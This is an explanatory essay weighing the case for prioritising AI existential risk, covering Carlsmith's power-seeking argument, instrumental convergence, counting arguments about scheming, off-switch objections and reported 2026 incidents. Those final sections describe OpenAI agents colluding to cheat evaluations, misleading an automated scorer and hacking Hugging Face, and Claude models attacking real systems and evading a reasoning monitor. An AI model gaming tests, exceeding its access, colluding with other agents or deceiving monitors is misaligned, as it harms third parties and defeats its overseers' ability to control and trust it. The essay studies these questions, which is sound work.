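# Arguments for and against prioritising AI existential risk, and why people change their minds

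## What it means to make AI existential risk a priority

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will permanently destroy humanity's long-term prospects, for example through human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some researchers think preventing this should be among humanity's top priorities. Others think the danger is too unlikely or too distant to rank so high, or doubt that anyone can do much about it yet. The dispute is only partly about probability, since people who agree on the probability can still rank the problem very differently, and people who disagree widely about it can rank the problem the same.

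The modern debate dates roughly from 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that greatly outperform humans in nearly every domain. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good with their careers, has ranked AI, together with catastrophic pandemics, at the top of its list of world problems since 2016. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make it a priority to reduce the danger of human extinction from AI, as with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories that day, and the number later passed 1,000. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads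 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Policymakers then moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025). 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* describes how, in 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke out of their test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. By that autumn company heads, politicians and researchers were arguing in public over whether to slow the technology down.

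### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Most writers start from the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013). An existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts the kinds by what humanity would be locked into: a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form it cannot escape. An AI takeover that left people alive but powerless would fit most naturally into the last kind.

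Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives several reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only early extinction can be the catastrophe. The end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster if successors with the same intelligence and capacity for wellbeing took over. A world run by sentient and flourishing AI systems might therefore not count as a catastrophe, which some find uncomfortable. And some outcomes without extinction look about as bad, such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to keep the whole world in misery forever.

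Greaves points out that if a dictatorship seized the world tomorrow, nobody living under it could be certain that it would last. If an existential catastrophe is defined by how much of the future's value an event actually destroys, the takeover would qualify only if it did last. Greaves considers this definition reasonable but worries that it is too broad, since helping somebody across the road would count if, through some unforeseeable chain of effects, it led to a permanent dictatorship a century later. She therefore turns to a definition based on lost expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability. This excludes an act that nobody could have linked to the disaster beforehand.

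Forecasting studies often ask about a catastrophe milder than extinction, one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. That would mean over 800 million deaths, far more than in the Second World War, but the survivors could rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was far larger, because extinction also removes all the history that the survivors might have had. Even people who reject his ranking need to distinguish extinction from lesser catastrophes, because their estimated probabilities can differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity in this way by 2100, and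 a 3% chance of it causing extinction. A quoted "P(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability of AI disaster, therefore means little without a stated outcome and date.

Harms below that level are serious but recoverable. AI systems already help fraudsters impersonate executives on video, reproduce racial bias from their training data and, according to some families, have encouraged users to kill themselves. These harms are not existential, and calling them so confuses the argument, because "existential" describes how much of the future is at stake, not how much a victim suffers.

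### Four judgements in one claim

Someone who calls AI existential risk a top priority is judging how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be. They are also judging how far extra work would make it less likely, and what else the same people and money could achieve.

The probability here is a degree of belief, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Bostrom compares the situation to standing outside a cave that may hold a hungry lion. The cave is either safe or not, but someone who cannot tell has reason to treat it as dangerous. How bad a catastrophe would be depends on moral views as well as facts. Greaves notes that philosophers dispute whether premature extinction would be enormously bad. On a person-affecting view, for instance, an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so the loss of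 future generations may count for little.

The 2023 statement is well known but leaves much of this unsettled. It gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it. It also doesn't rank AI against pandemics or nuclear war, or specify what anyone should do. Its preamble gave the aim as opening up discussion, and vagueness probably helped with that. The statement is quite good evidence that leading scientists and executives take the danger seriously, but weak evidence that the next million dollars should go to AI safety.

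It is possible to accept that AI poses a danger without making that danger a priority, as a 2025 Brookings commentary does. It treats misalignment, the mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intend, as a real and unsolved problem that developers must eventually face. But it advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent AI harms, because money is short and generally intelligent machines seemed far off. The premise about timing has held up poorly. In July 2025, Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician, but 80,000 Hours reports that by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were using AI to conduct AI research. The argument is still valid in form, and anyone with a different reason to think generally intelligent machines are far off could use it.

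### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual tool for combining these judgements comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives it in a quantitative form. The quantity of interest is the good that one extra person, or one extra dollar, would do. Nobody can estimate that directly, so the framework splits it into three parts:

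- **Importance** (or scale): the good done by solving the whole problem.
- **Tractability** (or solvability): the fraction of the problem that a doubling of current effort would solve.
- **Neglectedness**: how little effort already goes into the problem, and so how large a proportional increase one more person represents.

Written as a product, with each part as a ratio:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person)

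The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done by one more person. Suppose that 1,000 people work on a disease, that doubling their number would solve a tenth of the problem, and that solving all of it would save a million lives. One recruit increases the workforce by a thousandth, which solves roughly a ten-thousandth of the problem and saves about 100 lives. If 100,000 people were already working on the disease and everything else were the same, one recruit would save about one life.

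Neglectedness matters because people take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish as more people work on a problem. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort produces about the same progress. Going from 1,000 workers to 2,000 would then achieve about as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

Because problems differ so widely, 80,000 Hours scores each part on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, and adds the scores instead of multiplying. Effective Altruism Concepts records that in 2016 80,000 Hours scored risks from AI as over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries. 80,000 Hours calls such figures extremely approximate, and the comparison depends on a value judgement about how many years of healthy life a given reduction in extinction risk is worth.

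The method has other weaknesses. Tractability is the hardest part to score because it requires a forecast of what research will achieve. If "tractable" is loosely defined as "much progress per dollar", it already includes neglectedness, and the calculation counts neglectedness twice. Narrow problems also look better than broad ones, as malaria does beside "global health", so an advocate can improve a problem's score by defining it more narrowly. Scoring is harder still because AI companies do some safety work for commercial reasons. 80,000 Hours leaves such indirect effort out of the headcount and lowers the tractability score to correct for it, which is consistent but easy to forget.

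### A complete argument: the 80,000 Hours case

Many statements of concern about AI stop once they have argued that the danger is real. Qureshi (2026), in *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for 80,000 Hours, goes all the way to a ranking. It makes five claims, in this order:

1. AI could take over human work in some of the most economically valuable fields.
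2. Replacing that labour could transform society again, as farming and industry once did.
3. The change could be very fast, above all if AI systems speed up AI research itself.
4. A fast transformation would bring several grave dangers, some of them existential.
5. People can make progress on these dangers, and too few are trying.

The first claim concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Qureshi defines as AI that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks, or at least on the most economically valuable ones. The second rests on the view that human labour and ideas have always limited growth, and that machines would remove this limit if they supplied both. The third adds a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. The dangers in the fourth include AI systems with goals of their own, small groups that use AI to seize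 power, and easier access to biological weapons.

The order of the claims matters less than it seems to. Qureshi says that a reader can reject the story of rapid automation and still worry, since a narrow system that excels at biology could help someone design a pathogen. *Loss of control* reaches the same ranking by a different argument: people will probably build AI systems with long-term goals, such systems may seek power, they could succeed in gaining it, and people may deploy them without enough safeguards. It ends with the same fifth claim.

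The ranking depends most on that fifth claim, but Qureshi spends the least effort on the half about tractability. The evidence for neglect is concrete. A 2025 analysis counted 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the true figure is a few thousand. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organisation, employs 3,000 to 4,000. For tractability, Qureshi mainly argues that humans have some influence over AI because they choose how to design and deploy it. This is true, but it shows only that the problem is not hopeless. *Loss of control* helps by listing many technical and political approaches, but it does not estimate how much doubling the field would reduce the risk.

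Qureshi accepts that someone who wants to prevent the most suffering now might reasonably choose to work on factory farming, but argues that AI is often the better choice, partly because it would affect every other problem too. Readers who would rather work on both may find that persuasive, but it gives a specialist in animal welfare a better reason to think about AI than to change fields.

The claim is also about where one more person should work, and isn't a criticism of people already working on other problems. 80,000 Hours compares the world's efforts to a portfolio and looks for the problems whose share is furthest from ideal. It says its list of problems would have to be totally different if everyone took its advice. It adds that a person may have a hundred times the impact in a job that suits them better, which can easily outweigh a difference between two problems.

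### How a 1% estimate can outrank a 20% one

In an example with invented figures, Ines and Tomas are each deciding where to work. Ines puts the chance of an AI existential catastrophe at 1%, and Tomas puts it at 20%. They agree that 1,000 people now work on the problem, and that such a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as one from an engineered pandemic. They also agree that one more person working on pandemics would lower existential risk by one in two million. Their only other disagreement is about how much good a larger AI safety field would do.

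| | Ines | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an AI existential catastrophe | 1% | 20% |
| Share of that risk removed by doubling the field | 10% | 0.1% |
| Reduction in risk from 1,000 more people | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Reduction in risk from one more person on AI | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5 million |
| Reduction in risk from one more person on pandemics | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million |

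Ines should work on AI and Tomas on pandemics, even though Tomas is twenty times more worried about AI. Tomas's position makes sense because believing that advanced AI is very hard to control can both raise someone's estimate of the chance of a takeover and lower the value they place on extra work to prevent it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think it is virtually impossible to reduce the risk without stopping all AI development.

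80,000 Hours replies to such pessimists that the work would have to be extremely difficult for doing nothing to be the better choice. But Tomas proposes doing other work, not doing nothing. 80,000 Hours also cites Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two critics of the case for AI risk who still put the chance of catastrophic takeover at about 1%. It argues that if a plane had a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing, you would want people working to make it safer. That is true, but again, whether people should leave other work to do this depends on what that work is and whether they know how to make the plane safer.

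### Changing a probability and changing a priority

On the same numbers, someone can change their mind about the risk without changing what they do. Ines could move from 1% to 10% and carry on as before, since AI already came first. Tomas could double his estimate to 40% and still choose pandemics, because AI would come first only if his estimate passed 50%. But if he came to believe that doubling the field would remove 0.3% of the risk instead of 0.1%, he should switch to AI even with his estimate still at 20%. Ines would leave AI if her estimate fell below 0.5%, or if pandemic work turned out to be more than twice as effective as she had thought.

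Saying that somebody has "changed their mind about AI risk" is ambiguous. They may have raised or lowered their estimate of the risk, come to value future generations differently, lost confidence in a research programme, or found a better use for their time, and each of these changes would call for different evidence.

80,000 Hours says its ranking depends on the beliefs that AGI could arrive soon and transform the world, that existential and other catastrophic risks deserve special weight, that future generations matter, and that uncertain bets are worth making when the expected value is high. Without these beliefs, it says, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would move up. If it also gave no moral weight to animals and other non-humans, global health might come first. But if it cared only about people alive today, and still expected transformative AGI as soon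 as 2030, AI and biological risks would plausibly stay at the top.

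## The argument that AI systems could take control from humans

Ines and Tomas started from made-up probabilities. Estimating a real one requires describing how the catastrophe would happen and judging how likely each step is. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for one danger: that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, gain power to achieve them, and leave humanity permanently unable to take that power back. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Many later critics of the argument target his version.

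Carlsmith starts from the worry that building agents much better than humans at planning, learning and cooperating is "playing with fire", since humans have remade the planet by doing these things better than other animals. Some writers compare our position with that of chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on human decisions. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. They also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas humans can shape the AI systems they build.

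He puts more weight on a difference between AI and other dangerous technologies. A capable agent with the wrong goals might work against the people trying to contain it, whereas radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

### Six claims and a multiplication

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also have a reasonably accurate picture of what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith makes six claims about such systems, all for the period up to 2070, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier claims are true.

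| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
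| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to perfect alignment, the task of getting a system to pursue what its developers intend. But he thought strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release. On the step from serious damage to total loss of control, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that happen in other ways, and he later raised the overall figure to above 10%.

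Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can overstate or understate the risk. It understates the risk if people treat connected steps as independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and each of two safeguards has a 90% chance of failing in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing overall, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that both fail. The correct figure is 41%, because the failure of one safeguard is strong evidence that the world is careless. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, which should deal with this, but he warns that people find it hard to imagine what they would believe if the earlier claims had come true. People may also hesitate to give any single claim a very high probability, so an argument split into more steps tends to get a lower total. And a catastrophe could happen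 even if one of the claims were false, for instance if somebody built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity rather than because of strong incentives.

The method can also overstate the risk. An argument with few steps can leave necessary conditions unstated, and a detailed story can seem likelier than it is. Carlsmith admits that his story describes a very specific future, that he expects such visions to be wrong in general, and that the people he discusses it with most are heavily selected for being worried. As a check, he rebuilt the argument with three steps, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doesn't think this rules out bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

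Small changes to the estimates change the total a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five claims raises the total to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to just under 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The total is therefore not very informative, but the list of claims is useful because two people who disagree about the total can find which claim they disagree about.

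### Whether AI systems want anything

Carlsmith's argument about AI "seeking" power requires systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Software can do that whether or not it is conscious or has feelings, so the argument doesn't depend on treating a program as a person, which is a common objection to this language.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a more serious objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They contrast two views of AI systems. Under goal realism, a system has something like a slot that holds a goal, and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. Under goal reductionism, which they prefer, the system has learned many habits that different situations trigger, and a "goal" is a label that observers put on the resulting behaviour. They argue that there is little reason to expect training to produce a goal slot,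 because training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separate, reusable parts.

Their example is a hospital planning system. A language model proposes plans for an operation, a second program scores each plan by its chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. The system has an explicit objective, but if it searched through more plans, it would find ones that fool the scoring program, such as having staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate. The extra search would not lead it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

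The example is a good reason not to assume that a system that optimises something must have a master plan. But a system with habits of acquiring access, getting round obstacles and ignoring limits could be dangerous even without one. Belrose and Pope accept that a system trained on examples of goal-directed behaviour can usefully be described as having similar goals. They leave open which of its habits will prevail in unfamiliar situations, and Carlsmith's argument depends heavily on the answer.

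### Why very different goals might lead to power

Instrumental convergence, a thesis that Bostrom stated in 2012, is the usual reason given for expecting an AI system to seek power even if developers don't know what goals it will end up with. Some things are useful for achieving a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A robot meant to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Agents have a similar reason to acquire money, information and computing power, which are also useful for many goals.

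*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) expresses part of this idea mathematically. It defines the power of a situation as an agent's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals from it, and proves that in many environments the best strategies for randomly chosen goals tend to lead towards high-power situations. In a simplified example, an agent faces two doors, one leading only to being switched off and the other to a choice of three further outcomes. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so three times out of four it should take the second door.

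Philosophers have disputed how much follows from such results. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
- Many agents will in fact pursue power.
- Many agents will pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Carlsmith's conclusion depends on a catastrophic claim, that AI systems would seek enough power to take control from humans. Thorstad argues that much of the literature states that power would be useful to AI systems and assumes that they would therefore seek it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An AI system could likewise have a use for power but care too much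 about the consequences to take it. He concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish the catastrophic claim.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He points out that the existing theorems rest on narrow assumptions about goals and environments, and proposes a more general model in which an agent with unknown goals moves through a tree of choices and chance events. He finds that power is useful for most possible goals, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, an agent might reasonably choose either more money or more information. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If Tarsney is right, the thesis predicts little about most present-day systems and more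 about the ones people fear most, which makes it hard to test in time to act on the results.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that random goals would only bias agents towards certain choices, without guaranteeing any of them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that humans who can override a system are an obstacle to almost any goal it might have, so the direction of the incentive doesn't depend on how its goals were chosen. But the paper concedes that without knowing the size of this effect, we can't use the incentive to predict what a system will do. That seems right, because other things a system cares about can outweigh an incentive, just as Thorstad's scruples outweigh his interest in money. So a great deal depends on whether training gives AI systems anything like scruples.

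### Whether training would produce the wrong goals

Training can go wrong in two well-known ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing, because what they want is hard to specify. One system that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's top face when the system released it, so it learned to stand the red block on its end and let it fall. Even when the reward is right, the system may learn a goal that matches it only during training. A game-playing agent that was meant to open chests with keys also learned to value keys, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

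Thorstad accepts that errors like these will happen but doubts that they will be large enough to support the argument, which needs systems that place far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would also count as misaligned, but few people would object to it. He also thinks the standard examples come from very simple systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a machine that gives everybody tumours so that it can test cancer cures as fast as possible. Thorstad described this plan to GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons.

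One reply is that a model can give the right answer without acting on it. Developers could penalise any power-seeking they see, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that this might teach a system to seek power discreetly, or in situations that nobody monitors closely. A model's answers in an interview are weak evidence of how it would act, because a deceptive system would give the same reassuring answers as a well-behaved one.

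Some researchers have used counting arguments to try to show that deception is likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form, which is that there are many more Xs than Ys, so unless we have a strong reason to expect Ys, we are much more likely to get Xs. In a later report, Carlsmith applied this to scheming, where a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal afterwards. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, but only a fairly narrow set of goals would make a system behave well without an ulterior motive. This means that more kinds of schemers than honest systems could earn high rewards, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

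Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the counting argument. Their example is a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the number of ways to fill in the remaining answers while getting those 992 right has over 430 million digits. Almost all of those ways get most new problems wrong, so by the same reasoning we should expect the network to memorise its examples and fail at everything else. In practice, such networks do learn to add, even though networks are capable of failing in that way. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that are nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and these bad networks often lie close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

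On this view, it is a mistake to treat all possibilities as equally likely, because training strongly favours some outcomes over others. The faces of a die are equally likely to come up because people make dice that way. A die could conceivably come to rest at many other angles, but because of gravity it almost never ends up balanced on a corner.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the argument: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. They reply that an equally wrong hazy argument for memorisation would have sounded just as good.

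I think this is where the criticism is strongest — counting tells us little about a process that does not pick at random.

 

However, the parody does not show that training tends to produce good goals. It moves the dispute to what training rewards, which researchers can study by experiment. Networks that add correctly were trained with a reward that matched what their developers wanted, but alignment worries mostly concern cases where the reward does not match.

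### Whether people could simply switch it off

Many people find the argument odd because computers have off switches. When asked in 2016 about AI wiping out humanity, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wondered whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he saw AI as an existential risk, though mainly through malicious use. The psychologist Steven Pinker responded to the idea of an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer by saying that people shouldn't build one.

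*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs one counterargument as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. Each of these checkpoints gives humans an opportunity to intervene, so they can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

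Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are of little use. By definition it would be far better than humans at planning and persuasion, so it could foresee attempts to shut it down and prepare for them. It might also become so deeply embedded in power grids and finance that switching it off would do great damage. This argument is persuasive about a true superintelligence, but only because a superintelligence is defined as so capable. People might well be able to stop a system that was only somewhat more capable than they are. Carlsmith expects society to contain and learn from many failures of such systems, and points out that countries have refrained from human cloning and reduced their use of nuclear power after accidents.

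The decision whether to build a superintelligence at all looks more promising, but it requires people to recognise the danger in advance and cooperate. Swoboda and colleagues note that new abilities have surprised developers before, and that no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that humans can prevent the catastrophe, and the risk depends on whether they will.

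The same paper reconstructs a second popular objection, the Argument from Human Frailty. (A third, the Distraction Argument, concerns public attention and not whether a takeover could happen.) It goes roughly like this:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, such as carelessness, ignorance or malice.
2. If so, reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the risk.
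3. So we can reduce existential risk from AI by reducing those frailties.
4. We have good reason to reduce them anyway.
5. If we can reduce the risk this way, and have other reasons to do it, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues object that the opening claim is either doubtful or trivial. Researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combined their results. A defender could call that a collective frailty, but then every technological disaster comes from human frailty and the claim is trivial. The last step is also weak, because finding out which frailties matter may require studying the scenarios that the argument sets aside. Still, the argument contains good practical advice. If most catastrophes would result from ordinary carelessness, better engineering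 and regulation would prevent many of them without anybody having to settle what superintelligence would want.

### Whether losing control would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith gives his last claim a 95% probability and spends little time on it. Some people expect a very intelligent system to have good values. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, has said she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values such as the wrongness of killing. The standard reply is that intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals but doesn't make those goals better. Carlsmith observes that a program built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent.

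Others might accept that humans would lose power but deny that this would be so bad, because they hold a person-affecting view or expect our successors to be wiser than we are. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, provided that humans choose it knowingly and aren't forced into it.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Carlsmith's claims leave plenty of room for things to turn out well, but those of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, leave almost none. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In their view, its developers would have trained it without understanding it, its preferences would be very different from human ones, and it would kill people as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

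Carlsmith's estimate is much lower. Assuming that the powerful systems he describes are feasible and that people have strong incentives to build them, his remaining 2021 figures multiply to about 10%. Part of the difference is that Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing superintelligence, while Carlsmith's systems need only beat the best humans at some important tasks. But most of it comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that alignment would fail and that nobody could recover from the failure.

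To support this, they compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it produced people who use contraception. Training might likewise produce systems that behave well in the laboratory but pursue quite different goals once they have more options. The analogy is imperfect because evolution had no engineers who could inspect its results and change course. Belrose and Pope also deny that evolution had to give animals precisely the right inner goals. A frog that snaps at flies gets fed whether it is aiming at flies or at small black dots, and an AI system similarly only needs to behave well in the situations it is likely to meet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this well by arguing that a superintelligence would meet at least one situation that nobody could safely rehearse, a real chance to take over.

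*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical response to the book, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares don't state their premises clearly or offer a theory that data could refute. The complaint has some force, because if an AI planning a takeover would behave well beforehand, no amount of good behaviour counts against the theory. A danger that is hard to test for may still be real, but the difficulty should limit anyone's confidence in it. The book gives good reasons to think that nobody could currently show a superintelligence to be safe. Concluding that death is nearly certain also requires believing that almost every possible outcome of training is lethal, and that belief is open to the same criticism as the counting arguments.

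### What the OpenAI agents did in July 2026

For years critics could fairly say that the evidence came from toy games and thought experiments. In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* restated Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims that evidence could support or undermine, such as whether AI systems would be able to distinguish training from deployment. Several incidents in 2026 provided much richer evidence.

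The largest incident is the break-in at Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and described it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, to work on hacking exercises. The designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises can't be solved in the intended way. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the exercises were scored.

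The incident looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents had the narrow goal of passing a test, and pursuing it led them to acquire access, credentials and computing resources that belonged to other people. METR used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack. The tools classified 97 as interested in the scoring system and 66 as more broadly interested in shared infrastructure or credentials. Contrary to what simple versions of the thesis would predict, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the other agents. This suggests that self-preservation was not their overriding aim, but their willingness to make sacrifices for a group of AI agents is also worrying.

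The incident also weakens Thorstad's reassurance about moral understanding, published a month earlier. The agents often recognised that their actions were out of bounds, and sometimes that they were unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it would have been manipulative. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

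Thorstad's other point, that misalignment comes in very different degrees, still holds. METR found no agents trying to gain control over people. Agents worked hard to mislead an automated scorer, which they wrongly thought would read the records of their work, but signs of trying to deceive humans were rare and weak. A researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of their behaviour. That would fit Belrose and Pope's picture quite well, because habits that were useful in training would have appeared in a setting where nobody wanted them.

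The timeline matters more to the off-switch objection than the motives do. On 4 July, agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI investigated and paused some evaluations. On 6 July it wiped the system that agents had been using to exchange messages. It restarted the experiments the next day, and by 8 July agents were exchanging messages again. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off access, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model involved. People could intervene and eventually did, but OpenAI had earlier restarted the experiments when the problem was already visible.

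METR's findings have important limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents made mistakes. OpenAI set the period under study, and nearly all the evidence comes from one week. The investigation didn't cover whether the agents it studied would have done worse things in other circumstances, the question that matters most for Carlsmith's argument.

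### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic's alignment assessment (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. After a longer investigation, it decided that it had trusted the models' stated beliefs too much.

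It found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they pursued their task recklessly. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems installed. Researchers edited the evidence available to the model and reran it from different points in the incident. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

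These are failures of alignment, but they don't look much like scheming. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80%, though this doesn't establish how they would behave in the real world. The findings call for some caution because Anthropic was assessing its own products. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

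The incidents support the argument from human frailty fairly well. Somebody misconfigured a test, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But the misconfiguration only gave the models an opportunity, and their own behaviour turned it into an attack. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, but Anthropic's tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

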